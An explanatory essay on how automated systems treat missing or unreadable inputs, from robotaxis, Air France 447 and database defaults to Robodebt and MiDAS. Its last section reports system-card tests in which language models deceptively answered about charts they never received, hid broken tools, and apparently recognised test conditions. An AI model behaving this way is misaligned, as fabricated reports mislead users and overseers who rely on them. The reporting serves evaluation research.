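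Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose photographs were unreadable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded such photographs from their results. If a system reads 80 per cent of photographs and is right about 95 per cent of those, only 76 per cent of patients get a correct result.

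*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of screening for another retinal disease, compares ways of counting unreadable photographs. Leaving them out can make a system look better than it is. Counting them all as referrals means the system misses fewer sick patients but may refer more healthy ones. Researchers can also report them as a separate group, which shows a clinic how many patients will need another photograph or a specialist.

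### The San Francisco power cut

The Thai clinics had a steady flow of rejected photographs. Withholding is harder to manage when one fault affects many cases at once, because everyone affected needs help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the outage affected nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

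Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to the congestion in some cases.

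The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. A hypothetical example shows why they can fail in a large fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1 per cent of the time. If the cars need help independently of one another, about 10 need it at any moment, and more than 20 need it less than 1 per cent of the time. A staff of 20 therefore seems ample.

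Now suppose that a power cut leaves 300 cars waiting at dark traffic lights, and that each request takes a minute to answer. The same 20 people need 15 minutes to answer every car once. By then, the first cars they helped have reached the next dark light and may be requesting help again. As the wait grows, human review becomes a worse option, and another response may be better under the cost rule.

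Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology centre at Stanford's law school. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the support system treats each car as a separate case. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could clear a car to move while another is still blocking it.

Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that a car can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This information can replace hundreds of separate requests, but it also makes cars rely more on the four-way-stop rule and less on a person's judgement. The safety of the change therefore depends on how well cars apply that rule in heavy traffic.

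Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. Its account shows that confirmation requests added to the congestion, but not by how much, because it does not give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that blocked a road.

### Air France 447

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects in flight, the pilots have to take over immediately, because the plane can't stop and wait for help as a car can.

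On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), BEA, the French air accident investigator, traces the accident to the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure to determine airspeed. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the measured speeds no longer matched. The speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60.

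The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine thrust did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system rejected the speed data as its designers intended. This was reasonable, since an autopilot acting on a false reading of 60 knots might have corrected for a loss of speed that had not happened.

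The two copilots in the cockpit now had to fly by hand, in turbulence, without a reliable airspeed. The captain had left to rest. BEA gives the following times, counted here from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

- Within about 20 seconds, the pilot who was flying had raised the nose to as much as 11 degrees, and the aircraft was climbing.
- After 31 seconds, the speed on the left-hand display was valid again.
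- After 46 seconds, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot who was flying continued to raise it.
- After about a minute, all three displayed speeds were valid and agreed with one another.
- After about 97 seconds, the captain returned to the cockpit, with the aircraft already falling.
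- After 4 minutes and 23 seconds, the aircraft hit the sea.

The original fault had cleared up after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to its maximum height of about 38,000 feet and in serious trouble. A second failure began shortly after the captain returned, when all the recorded speeds became invalid again and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The warning's silence was as ambiguous as that of the line-calling system at Wimbledon.

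BEA lists several causes, including the pilot's control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall or connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed. However, BEA's records list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for each of them within the previous six months. The copilots had therefore practised the failure, but still did not recognise it when it came without warning at night over the ocean.

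Having a qualified person present was not enough. The autopilot handed control to the pilots because it had no reliable airspeed reading, but they had none either. They also had to work out what had failed while flying the aircraft. BEA's 41 safety recommendations include changes to pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

### Minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot safely continue its journey, it should reach a stable state that keeps the risk of a crash low, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". For a car, this usually means standing still, preferably away from traffic. If the car stops in a motorway lane, other drivers may still hit it.

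The San Francisco cars that froze in the street obstructed traffic, and Waymo later told its fleet to pull over and park. Parking takes more working equipment than braking, because the car has to find a space and steer into it. A car that has lost its cameras may have to stop where it is, so a car should pull over while its cameras still work.

Stopping is dangerous for some robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, argues that no single response is safe for every machine. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stop at once, but the survey gives three cases in which stopping immediately may be unsafe: a balancing robot, a platform carrying a person, and a robot holding something hot or fragile.

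A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. One can estimate how quickly it falls without these corrections by treating it as a weight on top of a stiff, upright rod. While the lean is small, it obeys

*θ″* = (*g*/*l*)*θ*,

where *θ* is the angle of the lean, *θ″* its acceleration, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *l* the height of the weight. If the weight is one metre above the floor, the lean soon doubles about every 0.22 seconds. A lean of 1 degree grows to 45 degrees in about a second and a half, which is too little time for a remote operator to understand the problem and respond.

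The robot therefore needs a safe response that works without outside help. It might crouch, step back, or put down what it is carrying before it switches off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that balance, braking and load support keep working when the network fails. It also recommends that a robot keep enough power to recover safely as well as finish its task. After a fault, the robot may be able to continue with reduced permissions, for example at a lower speed.

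A robot's earlier decisions can affect whether it can stop safely. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen has no good place to stop halfway unless its planner included a surface to put the pan on. The survey advises planners to choose reversible actions and keep stable intermediate states within reach. A robot that needs a fresh safety check for each step should obtain the check before it lifts the pan.

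### What withholding needs

Withholding needs a safe resting state, someone able to take over, and enough capacity for all the cases that the system defers. One can compare these requirements using three times. Let *S* be how long the resting state stays safe, *W* how long the case waits for help, and *A* how long the helper needs to understand the problem and act. Withholding is safe only if

*W* + *A* < *S*.

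For an unpublished holiday photograph, *S* is almost unlimited, so a slow reviewer is merely annoying. For a car blocking a junction, *S* may be a few minutes, or less if an ambulance is coming. For a robot about to fall, it is about a second. On Air France 447, *W* was almost zero because the copilots were already in their seats, but they had not yet understood the problem when the stall warning became continuous after 46 seconds.

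A designer can work on each of these times separately:

- Parking a car or putting down a load increases *S*.
- More staff reduce *W*, provided that the operator plans for the worst shared failure and not for an average day. During a backlog, staff can also help first those cases whose resting state will soon become unsafe.
- Practice reduces *A*, and so does telling the helper which input failed and what the machine was doing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

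If *W* + *A* cannot be made shorter than *S*, waiting for a person is unsafe. The designer must then decide in advance what the machine will do when the check gives no verdict, such as treating a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic lights are out.

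## What does a default value assert?

When waiting for help is unsafe, a program needs something to use in place of the missing result, and the simplest choice is a preset number. But every later step treats this number as a measurement. When the photograph filter enters a 0 for a file it could not open, nothing in the database distinguishes that 0 from a real score, whereas an energy bill marks an estimated reading as "estimated".

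Some defaults enter a system without anyone choosing them, because programming languages and databases have their own rules for missing values.

### Missing values in code and databases

As the photograph filter showed, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false. If an engineer shortens "block unless the score is at most *t*" to "block if the score exceeds *t*", the filter will therefore release photographs whose score is NaN instead of blocking them. Tests won't reveal the change unless one of them uses a NaN.

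A NaN can also change when one program sends it to another. JSON, the text format many web services use to exchange data, cannot represent NaN, so JavaScript writes "null" instead. When JavaScript then compares null with a number, it treats the null as 0. The failed score then counts as "certainly harmless", so even the rule "block unless the score is at most *t*" releases the photograph.

Databases that use the query language SQL mark a missing value as NULL. Comparing NULL with a number gives neither true nor false but "unknown", and two common features of SQL treat "unknown" in opposite ways:

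- A WHERE clause selects rows, and it keeps only those for which its condition is true. Both "WHERE score <= 0.5" and "WHERE score > 0.5" leave out a photograph without a score. This is safe on a website that publishes whatever the "<= 0.5" query finds. On a website that publishes everything and later deletes whatever the "> 0.5" query finds, the photograph stays up indefinitely.
- A CHECK constraint keeps bad entries out of a table, but it rejects only those for which its condition is false. A table of published photographs with the constraint "CHECK (score <= 0.5)" accepts one that has no score at all. To keep it out, the designer must also declare the column NOT NULL.

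Averages also hide missing scores. SQL's average function skips NULLs, so if one photograph scored 0.9 and nine have no score, the average is 0.9, the same result as giving each of the nine a score of 0.9.

### An image detector that contradicted its own evidence

These rules matter more when a system combines several checkers, because one missing score can change how the system weighs the others. Singh and colleagues found a case of this in their own detector for AI-generated images.

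Their system runs three detectors, which together produce five scores between 0 (real) and 1 (AI-made). AIDE supplies three of the scores, from three trained versions of the same design. Nonescape and a classifier based on the Swin network supply one each. A final model of 100 small decision trees combines the five scores into a probability that the image is AI-made.

At first, each detector returned 0 when it could not decode an image. Singh and colleagues realised that this counted as a confident vote for "real", and replaced the 0 with NaN. They had chosen decision trees partly because the software accepts missing scores. At each fork in a tree, the program compares one score with a number and sends the image left or right. If the score is missing, the image takes a default branch.

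During training, the software picks the default branches that work best for the examples with missing values. But this model's training data had no missing values, because it came from the period when a failed reading appeared as 0, so the data did not determine where an image with a missing score should go.

To find out what the model made of each substitute, Singh and colleagues gave it inputs that contained no information about any image:

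| All five scores replaced with | Probability of "AI-made" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 |
| The average of each score | 0.5990 |
| NaN | 0.9995 |

Half the images in the main test set were AI-made, so a model without evidence should have returned about 0.5. Switching from 0 to NaN had replaced near-certainty that an image was real with near-certainty that it was AI-made. The averages came much closer to 0.5, but the system's threshold was also 0.5, so even 0.5990 would have produced the verdict "AI-made".

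Singh and colleagues then tried 14 test files, most of them unusual or damaged. Nine received all five scores. Three were unreadable, including an empty file and a text file with a photograph's file name. All the detectors failed on these three, and the system correctly returned an error instead of a probability.

The other two files lost only some of their scores. One was a single-pixel image with four scores missing. Nonescape, the only detector still working, returned 0.019, but the system returned 0.9985. The other was a strip 4,096 pixels long and 3 pixels wide, with all three AIDE scores missing. The remaining scores were 0.2824 and 0.2245, but the system returned 0.9991. In both cases, every available score pointed towards "real", but the system reported the opposite with near certainty. It also warned that some detectors had failed, but a program that reads only the probability would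 miss the warning.

No one can tell from one pixel whether an AI made it, so Nonescape's 0.019 deserves no more trust than the system's 0.9985. The tests therefore show that gaps in the evidence outweighed the evidence, not that the system misjudged a real photograph.

### Scores that fail together

All three AIDE scores were missing because the three versions prepare an image the same way. They pick out its two flattest and two busiest patches, each 32 pixels square, and a strip 3 pixels wide is too narrow to contain one.

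Shared steps like this make backups less useful than they look. Suppose each of three scores is missing for 1 per cent of images. All three are missing for one image in a million if they fail independently, but for one in a hundred if they fail together.

AIDE was also the detector that returned NaN for every image on one type of Apple hardware. A bug in PyTorch, the software that ran the detector, caused the failure, which removed all three AIDE scores at once. The system did not record NaN as a failure at the time, so it presented a verdict based on two scores as if it were based on five, and the same document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Singh and colleagues have since changed the system to test AIDE with a dummy input at startup and run it on the computer's main processor if the result is not a valid number.

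### Deleting scores at random

None of the 2,080 images in the two test sets made a detector fail. To compare substitutes on ordinary images, Singh and colleagues therefore deleted scores at random from a set of 2,000 faces, half of them real photographs and half AI-made. They used one model trained on complete scores and others retrained with the same kind of gaps and the same substitute. The table shows the percentage of faces that each classified correctly:

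| Scores deleted | Training | NaN | 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Complete scores | 94 | 93 | 96 |
| 10% | With gaps | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| 25% | Complete scores | 86 | 84 | 92 |
| 25% | With gaps | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 50% | Complete scores | 73 | 70 | 84 |
| 50% | With gaps | 91 | 90 | 90 |

For the model trained on complete scores, the average was the best substitute at every rate of deletion. The other two substitutes, 0 and NaN, pushed its answers in opposite directions. Half the faces were AI-made, but with half the scores deleted, the model's mean probability of "AI-made" fell to 0.21 with 0s and rose to 0.76 with NaNs.

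After retraining, the choice of substitute value hardly mattered. A working detector presumably rarely returns exactly 0, so a model trained on enough failures can learn to treat a 0 as a missing reading. Whether a 0 means "certainly real" or "no reading" depends on the data used to train the model that receives it.

The results probably overstate how well all three substitutes work, because random deletion seldom removes all of AIDE's scores at once. The retrained models were also tested on the same kind of gap they had trained on. Singh and colleagues describe the model trained on complete scores as the one they had deployed, but the accuracy figures don't match. With nothing deleted, it classified 98.05 per cent of faces correctly, the same as a version retrained on these faces, while the deployed system classified 94.7 per cent correctly. The table therefore doesn't show how the deployed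 system would have performed with missing scores.

### Requiring two different designs

Singh and colleagues came to reject retraining as the main remedy, because a model can learn only from failures that someone has collected or thought of, and its response to any other failure is again arbitrary. They recommend a fixed rule outside the trained model that withholds a verdict unless detectors of at least two different designs have returned a score, with three scores from AIDE counting as one design.

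For the single pixel, only Nonescape returned a score, so the system would abstain. According to the paper's summary, the rule prevents both errors, but it does not prevent the error on the strip, for which two designs returned scores. For the strip, the system also needs to average the available scores instead of passing missing values to the decision trees. The average is 0.2535, which is consistent with both detectors.

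An engineer can read a rule like this and know what it will do, which is hard with 100 decision trees. But the rule counts designs without considering how good they are. In a second test set of 80 screenshots, the Swin classifier labelled every image "real", although 30 were AI-made, so when it agrees with another detector that an image is real, that is weak evidence. The rule also would not have caught the PyTorch bug, because two designs were still working. The system would have continued without AIDE, even though one version of AIDE had classified the faces as accurately as the whole system. An operator could also name the detectors that must return a score.

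There is little evidence for the rule. It comes from one team's software and two partial failures among 14 files that the team put together, and the team tested the rule on the same two failures that had prompted it. No failures occurred among the 2,080 ordinary images, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent for similar images. But 2,000 of those were faces of identical size and format, and people upload much stranger files, so no one knows how often the rule would make the system abstain in service. The finding about NaN is more secure, because one example is enough to prove that a missing value can act as a confident vote.

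### When a default value is reasonable

Statisticians call filling a gap with an estimate "imputation", and it can work well. The simplest version uses the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. This assumes that a failed check gives no information about whether the case is harmful, which was false for the document scanner when it failed more often on harmful documents.

Even a correct base rate can lead to wrong decisions when a program uses it as a default score and compares it with a threshold. If 1 per cent of uploaded photographs are violent and the filter blocks scores of 0.5 or more, giving every unreadable file a score of 0.01 means that all of them are published. Publishing them may be the least harmful option, but an operator should choose it after comparing it with the alternatives.

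The estimated risk also depends on whether the program keeps its uncertainty about the missing value. If it assumes the most common value, "no script", for the document that might contain a script, it estimates the probability of harm at 0.02 per cent. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.118 per cent, about six times as much.

A model trained on data with realistic gaps can do better than the base rate, because it can learn what a failure indicates. If damaged files in the training data are violent more often than intact ones, the model can raise its estimate for damaged files. This requires that someone has found out what the unreadable training files contained, and that failures in service resemble those in training. An attacker who discovers a new way to damage files breaks the second condition.

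An old reading is a good substitute for a current one when the quantity being measured changes slowly. Suppose the contents of a freezer are at −20 °C, must stay below −15 °C, and warm by at most 0.1 degrees a minute even when the power is off. If the thermometer fails, the system can rely on the last reading for almost 50 minutes. But a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in a second, so a reading of the gap to the car in front is out of date almost at once. A system that reuses old readings therefore needs an expiry time for each.

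An estimated energy bill is also low-risk because a customer who thinks it is too high can read the meter, and the next reading will correct any error. Two governments have applied default values to people who found them much harder to correct. Neither system used machine learning, but both made decisions about large numbers of people using defaults in place of information that their computers did not have.

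### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015. Its purpose was to recover overpaid benefits from people suspected of under-reporting their earnings. How much benefit a person was due depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the government used tax records that gave a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process:

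1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office's data.
2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to provide evidence that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person failed to do so, the agency demanded repayment.

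Suppose someone works for 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars each, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, which is wrong for each of them even though the annual total is right. The system then infers that the person hid 13,000 dollars.

The errors also tended to go against the recipient. People claim benefits when they have little or no work, so their earnings in those fortnights are likely to be below their average for the year. Averaging would have been harmless for people with a steady wage, but the scheme targeted people who were much less likely to have one.

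Recipients had reported their fortnightly earnings, but the agency lacked independent confirmation. As in the image detector, a substitute overrode the available evidence.

In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found that the scheme's results were frequently inaccurate and that its method broke social security law, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology". Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University, who analysed government data for the inquiry, had warned about the averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

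The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt ordinarily has to show that it exists, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to obtain these documents itself. The agency could have looked for the missing figures before demanding money. Instead, it left the search to people who might have thrown their payslips away, and treated a failure to find them as confirmation of the debt.

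Officials also kept the default from those who could have stopped it. The proposal that the Cabinet approved in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal advice against it. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled staff of another department while the proposal was being drafted. It also found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, whose 2017 investigation concluded that the scheme was lawful. The scheme then continued for more than two years.

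The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful in late 2019. The government later reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Some of the people charged with these debts may have been overpaid, but the averages could not show which ones.

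### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it decided fraud cases automatically. If a claimant did not reply to the agency, MiDAS found them guilty of fraud, whereas Robodebt used an average in place of missing records.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how MiDAS handled discrepancies between a claim and an employer's records. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant didn't respond in time, the system recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. They then owed the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.

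Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of determining intent. The agency had programmed it to infer intent from silence and from certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. An appeal court opinion published by vLex lists some of these answers, including "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings". The system therefore lacked a finding on intent in every case, whether or not the claimant replied.

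Claimants had many innocent reasons for not replying. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had already ended. Another opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes questionnaires that went to dormant online accounts and others that the system never sent. Some of the people who sued had moved. The form did not warn claimants that silence would count as fraud, although the agency's consultants had recommended making the consequences clear.

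In these conditions, a claimant's silence is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and that 60 per cent of the 900 innocent claimants never reply. Even if every guilty claimant stays silent, only 100 of the 640 silent claimants are guilty, or about 16 per cent. If some of the guilty reply, the share is lower still.

MiDAS also used averages. When an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, the agency spread the claimant's earnings evenly over the weeks, so a gap in the records could be filled with a precise weekly wage. A notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, stated that she had earned 733.45 dollars in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The system calculated an overpayment of 362 dollars for each of those 13 weeks, or 4,706 dollars in total, and added a penalty of 18,824 dollars. Cole's case illustrates the averaging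 but does not show that an innocent person was accused, because she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while she was bankrupt.

The state later reviewed the decisions. A first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers people who had not appealed:

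| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These are error rates for findings of fraud, not for findings of overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. MiDAS therefore often identified a real problem with a claim. Its main error was to treat silence as proof of intent, which made each debt up to five times as large.

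The table also cannot show how much the investigators helped. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so their cases may have been stronger from the start. According to the court, staff sometimes applied the same rules as the computer, and a person who must record fraud whenever a questionnaire is unanswered will make the same mistake as the software.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to be noticed quickly because the people affected would complain. Many of those accused by MiDAS did not know about the accusation. The agency sent its findings to the same addresses and online accounts it had used for the questionnaires, and claimants had 30 days to appeal. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. The agency also had little financial reason to look for its mistakes. A state fund that received the penalties and interest grew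 from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who worked on its policies, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In September 2015, a month after the agency had stopped making fraud decisions automatically, the US Department of Labor told it that such decisions required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations.

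The state agreed to refund more than 20.8 million dollars after its review. In 2024, a Michigan court approved a separate settlement of 20 million dollars for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency's supervisors did not have to pay damages in the federal case because an appeals court ruled in 2023 that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, 2023, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

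Michigan's reforms replaced the defaults with attempts to obtain the missing information. Trained staff now decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need to know more. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that also requires the agency to collect wage records that show which week the wages belong to. This takes more work than dividing a total by 13, but it gives the agency a weekly figure it can compare with what the claimant reported.

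## What do language models do when they must answer about something they cannot read?

Robodebt and MiDAS filled gaps in their data by fixed rules, so anyone who could read the code could tell what would happen if a letter went unanswered. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compose a new response each time. Suppose someone asks how many lines a chart contains, but the chart fails to upload and the model receives only the question. The model may reply that it has received no chart, or it may reply "four", which looks just like an answer based on the chart.

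OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, describes two tests of how models respond when they cannot access the information they need. In the first, OpenAI deleted every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its previous leading model, o3, replied deceptively 87 per cent of the time, meaning that it misrepresented its reasoning or actions. In the second, OpenAI asked questions that required web browsing while the browsing tools were broken, and o3 replied deceptively 61 per cent of the time.

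### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this behaviour to the way developers score their models. To "hallucinate" is to state plausible falsehoods.

The usual score, plain accuracy, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that has no idea which of four options is right therefore earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If developers also reward right answers this way during training, the model learns to guess.

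A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and *k* the number of points it loses if the answer is wrong. Answering earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering pay only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the examiner sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solves for *k*:

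*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −2 points on average. For *t* = 0.25, the penalty is a third of a point, and the same guess earns 0 on average.

This is equivalent to Chow's rule for rejecting characters. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *k*. The first loss is 1/(1 + *k*), or 1 − *t*, times the second.

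OpenAI's results for two of its smaller models show how much the penalty matters. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without access to the web. The scores below follow from the shares of right and wrong answers:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 Thinking Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score without a penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
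| Score at *t* = 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4 per cent of the credit for a right one. At *t* = 0.5, however, both models would have scored higher by never answering, because more than half of the answers each gave were wrong.

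A penalty only helps if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. If a model is 90 per cent sure of answers that are right 30 per cent of the time, it will keep answering at *t* = 0.75 and lose an average of 1.8 points per question. The right penalty also depends on the use. A pub quiz player should always guess because a wrong answer loses no points, but someone asking about a drug dose may want an answer only if the model is 99 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating *t* in the question.

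### Training a model to admit failure

When it trained GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks covered three situations in which earlier models had often been deceptive:

- In coding tasks, the model lacked something essential, such as a network connection or the right hardware, or the task was too large to finish.
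- In tasks that required tools, OpenAI switched the tools off or made them return error codes.
- In other requests, OpenAI removed important content, such as the image that a question was about.

After this training, the rates of deceptive replies were much lower:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the chart | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
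| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

The tests closely resemble the training tasks, so part of the improvement may come from practice on these particular failures. In coding, however, GPT-5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

The chart test would also give a perfect score to a model that always claimed it saw no chart, because every chart in the test is missing. To detect such a model, a tester would also have to ask the same questions with the charts attached and count how often the model wrongly reports that they are missing.

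GPT-5 Thinking improved much less on questions that cannot be answered for subtler reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether a language model abstains when a question is underspecified, ill-posed or fundamentally unanswerable. "How long does the train to Newcastle take?" is underspecified because it leaves out where the journey starts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for abstention, up from 44% for o3.

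A simple program could detect a missing chart by counting the attached files. But the question about the train looks complete, so the model has to work out that a fact is missing. Learning to report missing files may therefore do little to help a model report missing facts.

Recall also does not measure needless abstentions, so a model that abstained on every question would have a recall of 1. A tester also needs the precision, which is the share of the model's abstentions that were justified.

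### "Only output an integer"

The improvement on missing charts did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
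| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary use of ChatGPT | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI found that some prompts in the chart test had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". The model had to either follow the instruction or abstain, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow it.

The strict format is only part of the explanation, as OpenAI acknowledges. The rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1 answered no more often under the same strict instructions than under lenient ones, so a strict format does not by itself make a model invent an answer. The format influenced GPT-5.2 more than it did GPT-5.1.

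These rates may not be comparable with the 9 per cent for GPT-5, because OpenAI counted deceptive responses in the earlier test and attempted answers in the later one. A reply such as "I can't see the chart, but charts like this often have four lines" is an attempt but isn't deceptive. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI used the same measure for both.

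The instruction "Only output an integer" forces the model to either give a number or disobey, since no integer means "there is no chart". People usually give such an instruction because a program will read the reply. They want to keep out sentences like "The chart appears to show four lines", and probably never considered a missing chart. If the model outputs 4, the program stores it as a count. If the model explains the problem instead, the program may stop with an error, which at least prompts someone to look. The same conflict arises in guardrails when a model's verdict is not in the format the program expects.

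A better instruction would be "Output an integer, or NONE if there is no chart". The program then has to store NONE as a missing value, not as 0.

The figure for ordinary use comes from automated monitors that check the model's reasoning in a large sample of conversations. GPT-5.2 was much less deceptive than GPT-5.1 by that measure, but it was far more likely to answer questions about charts it had never received. A general measure of honesty can therefore improve while a rare but serious failure gets worse. A company whose software sends charts to a model should separately test what the model does when the chart is missing, with the exact prompt the software uses.

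### Broken tools in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test in its contents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model deceives users about coding work and a broken search tool, but none about images. So neither document shows whether OpenAI has reversed the rise seen in GPT-5.2.

In the search test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, which is less capable than Astra. These are large improvements, but the ratios don't give the actual failure rates. A ratio of 10 could mean a fall from 50 per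 cent to 5 or from 1 per cent to 0.1.

OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it gives its models to prevent such deception, so people who use its own apps may see fewer failures. But models may also behave better in tests than in real use. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it was treating the task as a test in 8.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.75 per cent in the original work. A model might also recognise a search tool that never responds as a test.

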